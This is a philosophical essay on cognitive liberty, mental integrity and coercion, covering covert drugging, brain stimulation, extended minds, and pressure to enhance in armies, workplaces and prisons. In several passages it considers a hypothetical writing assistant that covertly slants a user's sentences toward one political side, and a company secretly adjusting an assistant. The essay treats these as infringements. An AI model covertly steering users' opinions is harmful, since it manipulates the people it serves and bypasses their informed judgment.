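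A medication that a person chooses to take can act directly on her brain without taking away her control. A woman with an attention disorder might read about a stimulant, discuss it with her doctor, try it for a month and stop if she dislikes the effect. She cannot resist the drug's effect by reasoning, but she decides whether to keep taking it. If a colleague slipped the same dose into her tea, it would affect her brain in the same way, but she would not have that control.

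"Direct" is also hard to define. If it means that an electrode must touch the nerve cells, stimulation through the scalp is indirect, and most consumer devices fall outside the category. If it covers anything that bypasses the senses, the category includes nerve stimulation elsewhere in the body to relieve pain. Zohny and colleagues add that an influence can bypass the senses without bypassing reason. In an experiment they describe, three people played a game like Tetris together. Two of them told the third whether to rotate a block by having a machine stimulate the visual part of his brain, so that he perceived a flash of light. Sometimes they deliberately sent a false signal, and he had to consider whether to trust it. Although the message bypassed his eyes, he could assess it as he would a spoken one.

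The philosopher Neil Levy rejects the idea that the brain deserves special treatment. The weaker form of his 2007 principle of ethical parity holds that changing someone's surroundings is as objectionable as changing her brain, to the extent that the same objections apply to both. If it is wrong to increase a customer's appetite with a hidden drug because she cannot monitor the effect, it is wrong for the same reason to do it with a scent too faint for her to notice. Ligthart reports that Levy also blames indirect interventions for far more injustice, harm and inequality than direct ones. That is plausible as a claim about totals, since propaganda reaches millions of people and electrodes reach few, but it does not show that a typical advertisement is worse than a typical covert drugging.

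Judging influences on the brain and influences from our surroundings by the same standard does not settle whether to be stricter about surroundings or more relaxed about brains. Defenders of nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how the options appear without removing any, often say that a nudge merely replaces one influence with another of the same kind. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, so it may as well be fruit. Douglas, in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, argues that this defence extends to interventions in the brain. One possible reason is that meals, sleep and coffee already alter the brain's chemistry, so there is no neutral setting to preserve. Anyone who thinks this defence could not excuse drugging someone covertly therefore has a reason to doubt that it excuses the cafeteria's placement of fruit.

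### Bypassing that leads to estrangement

Zohny and colleagues conclude that what matters is whether an intervention bypasses reasoning. They compare three ways of convincing someone that the Earth is flat. In the first, a speaker argues for it, and the listener can weigh the words and the speaker's reliability. In the second, a device stimulates the listener's auditory cortex so that he hears the same speech without any sound. In the third, a device changes his brain so that he believes it without ever considering it. Only the third removes his chance to check the belief against his other beliefs. No existing device can insert a belief this way, and they use the case only to isolate the difference that bypassing reasoning makes.

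Defining violations by bypassing alone, however, would make mental integrity another name for part of autonomy. *A healthcare approach to mental integrity* (2024) identifies this as the main problem for definitions based on control. Zohny and colleagues therefore also require that the bypassing reliably lead to alienation, in which people feel distressingly separate from their own thoughts, feelings or traits. Some patients who receive DBS for Parkinson's disease have described this, though how often it happens is controversial.

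Given the second condition, a treatment can increase a patient's autonomy while damaging her mental integrity. She may decide that steadier movement is worth some estrangement, and the treatment may then give her more autonomy because it lets her pursue things she cares about more deeply. A patient whose surgeon misinforms him has lost some autonomy, but his mind is still coherent when he finds out and becomes indignant.

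The second condition also excludes some of the worst cases. The selfish father whose values scientists replaced overnight felt no estrangement, because the scientists had changed the standards by which he would have objected. In a less dramatic example from Douglas and Forsberg, a barista secretly puts a mild, short-acting antidepressant in the coffee of a regular customer who seems a little down, and the customer feels better for a few hours. On this account, neither man has lost mental integrity, although both could complain about their autonomy. Estrangement is a harm that deserves its own name, but a right that protected people only against estrangement would leave them exposed to skilful manipulation.

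### How far a legal right should reach

Ligthart compares three ways human rights law could define the scope of a right to mental integrity. Under the first, the Mental Control View, people have a right to control what happens to their own minds. Ligthart thinks control may explain why the right is worth having, but that a judge can't use it to determine which influences infringe the right.

Under the Direct Harmful Interference View, which comes from Ienca and Andorno (2017), an action threatens mental integrity only if it involves directly accessing and manipulating neural signalling, happens without the person's informed consent, and causes physical or psychological harm. These conditions are specific, but Ligthart objects to two of them. Requiring directness would exclude threats and harassment, which human rights law already treats as possible infringements. Requiring harm would exclude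 secretly using an electric current to make someone happier or less aggressive.

Zohny and colleagues also reject the condition about consent, because a patient who agreed to DBS can still end up estranged. This shows that consent does not prevent the damage, but not that anyone has violated the patient's right, since people can normally waive their rights. The more serious difficulty is that consent may not cover what happens, as Ana's did not cover her loss of ambition. Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel think people who frame these questions in terms of rights generally put too much confidence in consent.

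Ligthart prefers the Significant Mental Interference View, which holds that the right covers any non-consensual interference above a threshold of seriousness. The view builds on Douglas and Forsberg's comparison with bodily integrity, in which waving a hand near someone's arm so that the hairs quiver has too slight an effect to infringe her right. Bublitz's version covers substantial changes to mental functioning, capacities or important mental states, including unwanted improvements such as forced cognitive enhancement. The directness and harm of an interference matter later, when someone has to justify it. Interference that leaves the person less control or causes more suffering needs a stronger justification, just as operating on an unwilling patient needs a stronger justification than pricking them with a needle.

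Four cases show where these views differ. The first is the barista's antidepressant. In the second, a cinema hides a single frame advertising a soft drink in a film. In the third, a writing assistant completes a user's sentences in favour of one side of a political question without telling her about the slant. In the fourth, a father honestly tells his grown son that he finds him a disappointment.

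| Case | Mental control | Direct harmful interference | Significant interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert antidepressant | Infringes, because the customer had no say | Does not infringe, because there is no clear harm | Infringes if a few hours of better mood are significant |
| Subliminal advert | Infringes, because the viewer cannot monitor it | Does not infringe, because it arrives through the eyes | Probably does not infringe for a soft drink |
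| Biased writing assistant | Unclear, because the user can reject each sentence but does not know about the slant | Does not infringe, because it arrives through the eyes | Depends on how far her opinion moves |
| Harsh, honest remark | Unclear, because the son did not want it but can dispute it | Does not infringe, because it arrives through the ears | Infringes if the effect is large, unless an exemption applies |

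Under the Direct Harmful Interference View, none of the four cases is a violation, not even the covert drugging, which seems a clear one. More cases count as infringements under the Significant Mental Interference View, but the results are strange, since the father's remark may be an infringement when the hidden advert is not. Ligthart can correct this only when asking whether an infringement is justified, because the father's freedom to speak honestly weighs heavily and the cinema has little justification. Douglas and Forsberg suggest considering the means of influence as well as the size of its effect. A disgusting story and a spiked drink can both make someone retch, but only the drink infringes bodily integrity. Likewise, a good argument may greatly change someone's mind without infringing their right over it.

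Ligthart gives three reasons why the broad view would not outlaw everyday influences. Human rights mostly bind states rather than private people. People also consent, at least implicitly, to many of these influences when they read the news or sit in a crowded pub. And a right with a wide scope can still be restricted for good reasons. German constitutional law, for instance, protects even feeding pigeons in a park, but towns can sometimes restrict it.

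The first reason exempts the father, but it also exempts advertisers and software companies, whereas Bublitz and Merkel wanted protection against third parties as well as the state. Ligthart acknowledges that the second doesn't cover influences people are unaware of. The user of the writing assistant agreed to receive suggestions, but she could not have agreed to a slant in them that she didn't know about.

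The slant might also be an accident of how the company trained the program. Some philosophers define the right as protection against intentional interference only. They do so partly to explain why compulsory brain treatment for offenders seems worse than prison, which also changes people's minds, but as a side effect. Ligthart replies that drugs given to suppress an offender's sex drive can also cause depression, and that requiring intention would leave the offender unprotected against the depression. For the same reason, the writing assistant's user should not need to prove that someone planned the slant, although a deliberate slant would deserve more blame.

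### Reasons and nudges

In *The Right to Mental Autonomy*, Ratoff (2024) judges an influence by whether it gives people reasons. On this view, people have a right to form their attitudes in light of reasons, and Ligthart quotes a formula that requires the reasons to be "overt", meaning that they do not bypass a person's awareness. Covert drugging and subliminal adverts violate the right even if their effects are small and harmless. The father's remark does not, because his son can consider, dispute or accept it. These verdicts fit common opinion better than those of any view in the table.

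The writing assistant is harder to classify. Every sentence it suggests may contain a reasonable argument, but the user does not know why she keeps seeing arguments for one side. A newspaper columnist also selects arguments, but readers know that columnists have opinions and can allow for that. If the reasons must be overt, the hidden selection probably counts against the assistant, even if each suggestion is acceptable on its own.

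Ratoff accepts that the right also rules out advertising and nudging that give no reasons. A perfume advertisement, for example, may show a handsome couple on a beach and tell viewers nothing about the perfume, and a cafeteria may put fruit at eye level or use small plates to make portions look bigger. Ruling out some practices is welcome, such as the endless newsfeeds and randomised game rewards that Douglas and Forsberg describe as a grey area. But a man who plays cheerful music to lift a friend's spirits also gives her no reason to be cheerful, and if moods count as attitudes, he needs her consent or an excuse. Ratoff describes rational methods as the only "fully permissible" ones, which leaves room to say that the man and the cafeteria do something slightly wrong that its benefits outweigh. Many people would deny that they do anything wrong.

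One way to reduce this problem is to argue, as Levy does, that nudges do give reasons. For example, diners may reasonably take the fruit's prominent place as a recommendation. Douglas argues in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* that such defences would also cover some interventions in the brain. On Ratoff's view, then, much harmless persuasion violates the right if "reason" is defined narrowly, but if the definition is wide enough to include the position of a fruit bowl, some brain interventions may also count as giving reasons.

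Giving people reasons may also protect them less than it seems to. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) argues that a person can reason well under a nudge and still serve the designer's purposes, because the designer relies on her to guide herself toward them. A writing assistant could do the same by giving a careful reader sound arguments in an order that suits the assistant's owner.

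### Would the right restrict everyone else?

Crutchfield argues in *Mental Privacy, Cognitive Liberty, and Hog-tying* that strong protection against mental influence would restrict everyone's use of their own liberty. The argument borrows from an old problem about property, which philosophers call the hog-tying problem. When a neighbour cooks with her windows open, tiny particles of her dinner drift into your house. If your property rights forbade every such intrusion, she could not cook what she liked in her own kitchen. Rights meant to secure people's freedom would then leave them unable to use it.

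Minds are even more exposed than houses. A picture frame changes how the colours inside it look, and the wording of a public health choice changes which option people prefer. Crutchfield also cites findings that people are more likely to help a stranger after finding money and less likely to when they hear loud noise. Later researchers failed to reproduce the best-known result about found money, but the effects of wording are well established and are enough for the argument.

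Crutchfield then tests several ways to decide which influences violate the right. Forbidding influences that bypass reason would forbid too much, because the effects of wording bypass reason too. Forbidding only trickery would let a state openly force prisoners to accept brain treatment. Forbidding only pressure would protect the prisoners but allow someone to be drugged in secret. Intention doesn't work as a test because novelists and picture framers also intend to affect people's minds. The size of the effect doesn't work either, because wording can change a medical decision while a subliminal advert changes only a choice of product. Crutchfield concludes that defenders of cognitive liberty must either permit all these influences, and so give up their position, or forbid them all, and so severely restrict what everyone may do.

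Libertarians have tried to solve the problem about property in several ways, but Crutchfield thinks none of them works for minds. They could allow any intrusion that comes with adequate compensation, but then a company could scan people's thoughts for profit if it paid enough. They could allow intrusions that everyone can return, such as turning a car round in a neighbour's driveway, but this would protect people from brain devices only until the devices became common. Or they could allow some "elbow room" for minor intrusions that nobody commits for the sake of intruding, but companies would easily meet that last condition because they intrude to make money.

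The argument is weakest where it considers each dividing line separately. A rule against trickery or pressure would cover both the secret dose, which involves no pressure, and the compulsory treatment, which involves no trickery, and Crutchfield accepts that ordinary influences rarely use pressure. Hard cases would remain, such as a shop that words its prices misleadingly, but a rule can be useful without deciding every case. Aas replies differently in *In defence of mental integrity*, arguing that a right to integrity protects a boundary so that an underlying system keeps working as a whole, and that not every crossing without consent is a trespass. A country can defend its borders without treating a neighbour's radio broadcasts as an invasion. Aas admits that the right still needs to be fully specified.

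Crutchfield still accepts a right against surveillance of one's mind and a freedom to use neurotechnology that harms nobody else, and expects other rights to deal with the worst intrusions. For example, a government that put a drug in the water supply to make citizens obedient would violate their bodily integrity. Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel similarly consider a right to mental integrity superfluous, because the concepts of autonomy, manipulation, privacy, bodily rights and harm already explain most of what is wrong in these cases.

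Two examples from Douglas and Forsberg test this. In one, a housemate who is training as a neuroscientist sneaks into your room at night and relieves the pain in your leg by holding magnets just above your scalp. She never touches you, so bodily integrity as the law usually understands it may not apply. Entering your room is part of the wrong, but what she did would still seem wrong if you had dozed off on a shared sofa. In the other, the barista gives a wheezy customer a hidden asthma drug instead of an antidepressant. The two drugs interfere with the body to a similar degree, yet Douglas and Forsberg find the antidepressant more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way. Not everyone shares that intuition, and Crutchfield reports having none in favour of a special right over the mind. The magnet example is better evidence for such a right. Saying that the housemate disregarded your autonomy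 describes the wrong but doesn't give you a legal claim against her, which a right to mental integrity would.

These arguments do not restore an unlimited right over one's own mind. Crutchfield is correct that defenders of the right leave the hardest question unanswered when they call for more research or public debate on where to draw the line. But the objection is much weaker against a right that yields to free speech and ordinary social life than against one that forbids every uninvited influence.

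### When a device is part of the mind

All these proposals assume that we know where a person's mind ends. Most seem to place the mind inside the head, but in 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that it can extend further. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) retells their example. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has dementia, looks up the address in the notebook where he writes down what he needs to know, and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers say that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They argue that if we would count a process as mental when it happens inside the head, we should also count it as mental when it happens outside.

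Critics reply that this is too broad, since almost anything people consult could become part of their minds. Some philosophers therefore require a closer connection, in which the person and the object continuously influence each other. A phone that someone uses all day might meet this condition, but a camera used for one photograph would not.

Tesink and colleagues work out what the extended mind thesis would imply for mental integrity, without defending the thesis itself. If it is true, tearing the museum's address out of Otto's notebook interferes with his mind just as erasing Inga's memory with a drug would interfere with hers. Tampering with someone's phone could violate mental integrity in the same way, and so could imprisonment, because it separates people from the devices they think with. Brain devices would then no longer pose a unique threat. The stronger form of Levy's parity principle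 rests on the same thesis. It holds that because minds extend into the world, altering a person's external aids to thinking is morally on a par with altering her brain, other things being equal.

An implant could also gain protection. Tesink and colleagues discuss a woman with severe depression whose symptoms improved markedly with an implant that monitored her brain and stimulated it only when it detected the onset of symptoms. If a device in such constant exchange with her brain has become part of her mind, switching it off against her will interferes with her mind, even though switching it on was also an interference. On that view, removing Patient R's implant would also be an infringement in itself. If Patient R's mind was only in her brain, the case for an infringement depends on showing what the loss did to her. In practice, the two views differ mostly in what must be proved, since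 her suffering supports a complaint on either.

Some people are also deeply attached to AI assistants. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) argue that institutions infringe cognitive liberty when they treat long, personal exchanges with these programs as a user's mistake. One of their examples is OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 users. Many protested, and commentators took the protests as evidence of unhealthy dependence. Bye and Kuhlmann reasonably object to dismissing what users say about their own experience. But the protests show that the model mattered to people, not that it was part of their minds, since people also grieve when a café closes or a friend moves away.

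Otto's notebook keeps the entries he wrote, whereas an assistant composes new text each time, and the company that runs it can change how it does so at short notice. If the assistant is still part of the user's mind, secretly adjusting it to favour a political party is like rewriting Otto's notebook, and the user has a much stronger complaint than she would about an ordinary biased source. But the company would then also need her permission to fix a fault or withdraw an old version, and every user could veto changes that others wanted. Crutchfield's problem with the neighbour who cooks would then apply to software companies too. Requiring companies to announce changes, and to let users keep their records when a product closes, would give users some protection without giving each of them a veto.

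## When enhancement becomes coercion

People sometimes accept a change to their brains because they would lose too much by refusing. Ana chose her implant freely, but suppose her law firm had wanted her to be calmer and told her to get one or leave. Nobody would have drugged or deceived her, and she would have signed the consent form herself, but she could still complain that the firm forced her. Whether she would be right depends on what coercion is, and philosophers disagree about that.

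### Threats, offers and baselines

Most of the modern debate goes back to a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* reduces Nozick's analysis to six conditions, and Ana's case meets them all. The managing partner wants to stop her refusing the implant. He tells her he will take away her job if she refuses, which would make refusing less attractive to her than agreeing. She believes him and agrees, partly to keep her job. If she had wanted the implant anyway and the warning had played no part in her decision, he would not have coerced her.

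On this analysis, people are coerced only if they give in. If Ana refuses and loses her job, the partner has only tried to coerce her. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond disagrees and treats coercion as a technique that people can use even if it fails. His account better suits a right over one's own mind, because otherwise the people who lose the most by refusing to alter their brains could complain only of attempted coercion.

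A threat has the same logical form as an offer. In both, one person proposes to do something if, and only if, the other does something first. The proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the other person worse off than some baseline, such as their normal situation. A robber threatens a passer-by because he will make her worse off than normal if she keeps her purse. A travel agent only makes an offer, because a customer who doesn't pay gets no holiday but is no worse off than before.

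Nozick saw that people can disagree about what is normal. In his example, a slave owner who beats his slave every day promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Nozick thought that when these baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

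Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* became the standard work, relied on morality instead. He argued that a proposal coerces someone only if it would make her worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener, in *Coercion*, contrasts such "moralised" theories with others that leave morality out of the definition. Joel Feinberg looked at how harmful the person considers her alternatives and how much pressure she feels. Scott Anderson looks for someone using a large advantage in power to limit what another can do.

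In Ana's case, the choice between these theories changes the order of the argument. She expected to keep her job, so the firm threatened her relative to the expected baseline. Relative to the moral baseline, it threatened her only if it had no right to make an implant a condition of employment. Someone who accepts Wertheimer's definition can't use coercion to show that the firm wronged Ana. They first have to show that she was entitled to refuse the implant and keep her job, and cognitive liberty is a claim to that kind of entitlement. Coercion is easier to establish under a nonmoral definition, but establishing it doesn't show that the firm did anything wrong. A police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot also coerces him, and few people object.

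### Force and law

The most extreme pressure leaves a person no choice, as when nurses hold a man down and inject him. Kiener calls this physical coercion. Nozick's analysis excludes it because the man makes no decision, but three years earlier J. R. Lucas considered imprisonment the clearest example of coercion. They disagree mostly about how to use the word "coercion", since nobody thinks the man has consented. Courts have their own rules for forced medication.

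A legal mandate leaves people a choice but penalizes one of the options. Suppose a state fines every adult who refuses a pill that improves concentration. On Nozick's analysis, the mandate coerces everyone who takes the pill to avoid the fine. Feinberg and Anderson would consider how heavy the fine is and how much power the state has to enforce it, and could call the mandate coercive even if it were a good law. Wertheimer would deny that it coerces anyone if the state is entitled to impose the fine, or if the fine is so small that people can reasonably pay it instead of taking the pill.

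### Soldiers under orders

An army has an employer's authority over its members and can also enforce its orders by law. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) consider pressure to use risky brain interfaces a particular concern in the armed forces, which expect their members to obey, and less of a concern in civilian life for now. They report that American and Chinese planners are interested in silent brain-to-brain communication. Other proposals include steering drone swarms by thought and, if the device can also stimulate the brain, reducing pain and fear. In *Warfare at the speed of thought*, Gielas (2025) writes that such interfaces are already being field-tested in both countries.

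Suppose a soldier is ordered to wear a cap that dampens fear and will go to a military prison if she refuses. If she obeys for that reason, her case meets all of Nozick's conditions for coercion. A defender of the order can use Wertheimer's test to reply that, because soldiers have a duty to obey lawful orders, punishing her for refusing does not make her worse off than she ought to be. But this assumes that enlisting gave the army authority over how she feels. A volunteer knew that she might have to risk her life, but, like Ana, she may never have agreed to this particular change, and a conscript did not even agree to serve. How long the change lasts also matters, since a stimulant taken on night watch wears off by the next day, while an implant remains after the soldier leaves the army.

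Armed forces can pressure people without punishing them. In the early 2000s the US Air Force gave some pilots amphetamines for long missions, with a consent form that described taking the drug as voluntary. A pilot who declined would not be punished, but his commander could judge him unfit to fly that mission. If no pilot has a right to a particular mission, this is not a threat under Wertheimer's test. Feinberg would ask how bad the alternative seemed to the pilot, and it might have seemed very bad to someone whose career and standing depended on flying.

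The same problem affects the testing of new devices. International human rights law allows experiments on people only if they freely consent and the risks are proportionate to the benefits, but a soldier may not feel free to disappoint her commander by refusing.

Boothby (2026), in *Law on Brain Technologies in Warfare*, considers how existing law applies to interfaces that both monitor and influence a fighter's brain, including thought-controlled weapons. By December, an online series about the book had turned to human rights law (EuropeSays, *Still Human?*, 2026). Lloyd and Lambert (2026), in *Neurotechnology & the law*, see gaps in the rules on command responsibility and criminal liability when a device affects what a soldier decides or remembers. Kamienski, in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, worries that an interface with a built-in AI could weaken soldiers'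 autonomy and make them reason more like the algorithm.

An army can have reason not to use a device even if soldiers ask for it or can lawfully be ordered to wear it. Under the law of war, soldiers must refuse plainly criminal orders, and fear or revulsion may be what first makes a soldier question one. A device that dulled those reactions could make soldiers less able to refuse such orders.

### A condition of the job

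Civilian employers can dismiss people, though they cannot imprison them. Defenders of moralised theories of coercion point out that "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" is not coercive, while "Sleep with me or I will fire you" is. A demand to wear an EEG headset could resemble either. A crane operator whose lapses might kill people already has a duty to stay alert, and a headset that detected drowsiness would help enforce that duty. A proofreader has no obvious similar duty. Disability Insider reports that the Australian Human Rights Commission wants to draw a similar line, banning neurotechnology at work except to address the most serious safety risks in high-risk industries.

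The demand may also be unfair because the device is inaccurate. Erler and Müller note that researchers have questioned how reliably these headsets measure brain activity. Even a headset that measures attention well may not show whether a person is attending to her work or to her phone. A worker whose pay depends on the score has reason to learn whatever mental habits raise it, whether or not they help her do the job.

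Unlike Ana, someone applying for a new job has nothing to lose yet. Libertarians hold that an employer who makes the headset part of the job is only offering her something she has no right to and can turn down. Anderson's *Coercive Wage Offers* observes that if only threats coerce, the claim that employers coerce people into accepting jobs is demonstrably false. That has led some philosophers to argue that offers can coerce too. Zimmerman's article of the same title (1981) counts an offer as coercive if the employer actively keeps the worker from something better, for instance by offering her a badly paid job while preventing her from looking for work elsewhere. Feinberg required less. In his example, a millionaire offers to pay for the treatment that will save a poor woman's child if she sleeps with him. He did not cause the illness or her poverty, but Feinberg thought he coerced her because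 she had no acceptable alternative.

If only one company among many requires the headset, the applicant can work for another, and neither Zimmerman nor Feinberg would have much reason to call the offer coercive. If every company in her trade comes to require it, their offers may meet Feinberg's test for coercion, because changing trades could be unacceptable to her. They meet Zimmerman's only if the companies worked together to close off the alternatives. Nozick would still see a series of offers. The applicant has lost the same control over her mind on all three accounts, but they differ on whether anyone took it from her.

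### Release in exchange for treatment

Prisoners have far fewer alternatives than job applicants. Some states offer sex offenders earlier release if they agree to chemical castration, which uses drugs to suppress the sex drive. Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2023), in *The various faces of vulnerability*, also discuss antidepressants to reduce impulsive aggression and, as a future possibility, deep brain stimulation (DBS) for sex offenders. They cite a study in which transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) reduced self-reported aggression in a forensic population, but people in custody have reasons to understate their aggression.

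The argument that a prisoner can validly consent assumes that his sentence is just. Serving it is then both what he expects and what he ought to face, so the offer adds a way out and leaves him no worse off if he declines. The choice may be hard, but so is a cancer patient's choice between surgery and death, and we accept the patient's consent. The comparison is imperfect because the surgeon didn't cause the cancer, whereas the state runs the prison. A defender can reply that the state did nothing wrong by imprisoning him. This reply fails if the sentence is unjust, or if a judge adds two years in order to offer them back. The offer is then a threat by the moral baseline, as the slave owner's was.

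Prisoners also depend on the people who make the offer. Ligthart and colleagues distinguish this situational vulnerability, which lasts as long as the imprisonment, from vulnerability caused by mental disorder or brain injury. According to a review they cite, 10–20% of detainees have had a complicated mild, moderate or severe head injury, and another 30–40% may have had a milder one. Europe's anti-torture committee doubts that a man can freely choose surgical castration when the alternative may be indefinite confinement in a psychiatric hospital. Some lawyers would go further and presume that prisoners cannot voluntarily consent to any medical procedure that prison authorities initiate.

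Ligthart and colleagues argue that vulnerability can also be a reason for offering treatment. Treatment can sometimes reduce the vulnerability that comes from a disorder, even though a prisoner can do little about his dependence on the guards. Prison may also make him more vulnerable, since several studies suggest that it weakens self-control, with effects visible after three or four months. Refusing him effective treatment because he is vulnerable could therefore increase his vulnerability. Thomas Douglas and several colleagues argued in 2013 that even if an offender's consent to chemical castration is invalid, the reasons we care about consent often support giving him the option.

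Even without claiming coercion, critics can object that the state exploits the prisoner by taking unfair advantage of his situation. If a prison is so violent that almost anyone would take a drug to leave it, the state gains cooperation from conditions it had a duty to improve. This objection seems right, but it supports improving the prison more than withdrawing the offer, because withdrawal alone would leave him in the same violent prison with one fewer way out.

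In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to prohibit compulsory or coercive uses of neurotechnology in justice systems, including changing brain activity, and to require the strictest proof that any consent is real (Inside BCI, *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems*, 2026). The same article describes an Indian test in which a suspect in an EEG headset listens to statements about a crime while software looks for signs that he experienced it. Some suspects request the test to clear their names. If enough innocent people do so, a suspect who declines may look guilty, even though nobody has threatened him and the others chose the test freely.

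### Two workers and a pill

Competition creates the same kind of pressure at work. Mira and Omar are equally good analysts competing for one promotion, which each values at 10 points. Either can take a pill that improves concentration, but lost sleep and worry about side effects subtract 2 points. If only one takes it, that person wins. If both take it or both refuse, each has an even chance, worth 5 points on average. In each cell of the table, Mira's result comes first.

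| | Omar refuses | Omar takes the pill |
|---|---|---|
| **Mira refuses** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **Mira takes the pill** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Mira does better by taking the pill whatever Omar does. If he refuses, she gets 8 points instead of 5, and if he takes it, she gets 3 instead of 0. Omar reasons the same way, so both take it and get 3 points each, although each would have gotten 5 if neither had taken it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

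The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the cost is less than half the value of the prize, because taking the pill raises a worker's chance of winning by 50 percentage points whether or not the other takes it. At a cost of 6 points, both would refuse. The second is that the pill only helps one worker beat the other. If it also made each of them productive enough to earn another 3 points in pay, both would get 6 by taking it instead of 5 by refusing, and neither would have grounds for complaint. People who see enhancement as an arms race assume that most of the gains come at someone else's expense, while people who welcome it tend to assume the opposite.

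People not included in the table may also gain. The analysts' clients may get better reports, and their employer may profit from having two alert workers while promoting only one. The employer then has no reason to discourage the pill, even if both workers wish it had never existed.

### Pressure without a coercer

Omar has not coerced Mira under Nozick's conditions, because he told her nothing and may not even know that she is considering the pill. Kiener reports that almost all theorists assume that only a person or group, not circumstances alone, can coerce someone. Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* separates accounts that focus on the coercer from those that focus on the person under pressure. The more narrowly a theory focuses on how Mira's options have changed, the harder it is to explain why competition differs from a threat.

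John Stuart Mill took a wider view of coercion in 1859, when he counted "the moral coercion of public opinion" among the ways society controls people. Suppose most parents at a school give their children a stimulant and look down on a mother who won't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, like most writers on the subject, defines coercion in a way that excludes mere disapproval. Mill included disapproval because opinion can be as effective as law when a person depends on others' goodwill, and he thought people might as well be in prison as be shut out of earning a living. Philosophers similarly disagree about whether a family's unspoken expectations can coerce someone into donating a kidney to a relative.

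Mill's point about earning a living suggests a reasonable limit on what counts as coercion. Other parents do not coerce the mother merely by thinking less of her, and a rule against doing so would violate their own freedom of thought. The case is different if the school refuses to admit her child, or if her employer hears of it and passes her over. Surveys can measure how many people feel this kind of pressure, but not whether anyone has wronged them.

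I do not think Omar violates Mira's cognitive liberty. He has as much right to take the pill as she has to refuse it, and if his taking it infringed her right, that right would have to include control over what he does with his own brain. She has still lost something, because she must give up a promotion to keep her mind as it is now. Michael Garnett, as Kiener presents him, distinguishes between using the word "coercion" for what wrongs people and using it for constraints that are bad for them. Mira's constraint is bad for her, but it is not a wrong that Omar has done. Their employer is more to blame if he designed the contest to get them both to take the pill, since he could use a large enough bonus to achieve what he would not dare to demand.

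### Bans also coerce

A law against the pill would give Mira and Omar 5 points each instead of 3, and both might vote for it. But it would also coerce Noor, who works alone, competes with nobody and thinks better on the pill. The state would threaten to punish her for altering her own mind, which meets Nozick's conditions for coercion as fully as a law requiring her to take the pill would. Leary and Boire objected to drug laws on these grounds, and Dore-Horgan and Douglas's duty not to obstruct people who seek control over their thoughts would also count against the ban.

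Supporters of a ban could reply that Omar's pill harms Mira and that the state may prevent harm to others. Mill, who held that only such harm justifies coercion, would not have accepted this argument. In *On Liberty* he wrote that people who lose out in a crowded profession or a competitive examination have no right to be protected from that loss unless the winner used "fraud or treachery, and force". Taking a pill openly involves none of these, but taking it secretly when the rules forbid it defrauds the other contestants, which is how sport treats doping.

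A narrower measure could help Mira and leave Noor alone. The company could forbid the pill during the contest for promotion, as long as it could enforce the rule without testing everyone's blood. It could also make the prize smaller. If the promotion were worth less than 4 points, both workers would refuse the pill without any rule, because they would gain less than the 2 points they would lose by taking it. The pressure to enhance often comes from how much depends on winning, and reducing that takes away nobody's freedom to alter her mind. A general ban is easier to defend if the prize cannot be divided, the drug is dangerous, and few people would want it except to keep up with others.

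### May a state require people to become more moral?

If a state may sometimes forbid an enhancement to protect other people, it might also require one. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that it should, if anyone ever develops a safe and effective way to improve moral character. They start from the claim that harming people is much easier than helping them. One person can kill a thousand people in a day but can rarely save a thousand. As science advances, perhaps helped by drugs that make scientists cleverer, more people will have access to weapons that can kill millions. Human sympathy evolved in small groups and extends poorly to strangers. Education may improve it too slowly, so Persson and Savulescu also want research into biological means. They would make moral enhancement compulsory because the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer.

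In 2012 Persson and Savulescu imagined a computer called the God Machine, which monitors everyone's thoughts. It ignores petty lies and cheating, but when someone is about to commit murder, it changes the intention, and he believes he has changed his own mind. Persson and Savulescu say that people who would never have formed such an intention remain as free as before. A would-be murderer does lose some freedom, but they consider his victim's life worth more than that freedom.

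Under Nozick's analysis, this would not be coercion, because the machine never threatens anybody. It bypasses the murderer's reasoning without his knowing. A person can therefore lose control over his mind more completely without coercion than with it. The machine doesn't change innocent people's intentions, but it has to read everyone's to find the few it will change, so nobody has any mental privacy.

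The British philosopher John Harris objected in 2011 that such schemes would take away the freedom to fall. The phrase comes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes human beings "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argued that there is no virtue in doing what one cannot help doing, so a world without the possibility of evil would have no goodness either. He also doubted that stronger moral feelings would reliably produce better actions. For instance, a bystander made more horrified by violence might fail to use force against an attacker when he should. Harris put more trust in reasoning and education.

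Persson and Savulescu reply that many decent people already find murder unthinkable, and nobody considers them unfree or denies them credit for their kindness. That is a good answer for people who came to feel this way through their own experience. It is less convincing for a man whose intention a machine has just replaced. His case is closer to that of the selfish father whose values scientists altered while he slept. Harris needs to explain why the police may stop a murderer if the freedom to fall is so valuable. The best explanation is that an officer who seizes the murderer's arm prevents the killing but leaves him to make up his own mind about it.

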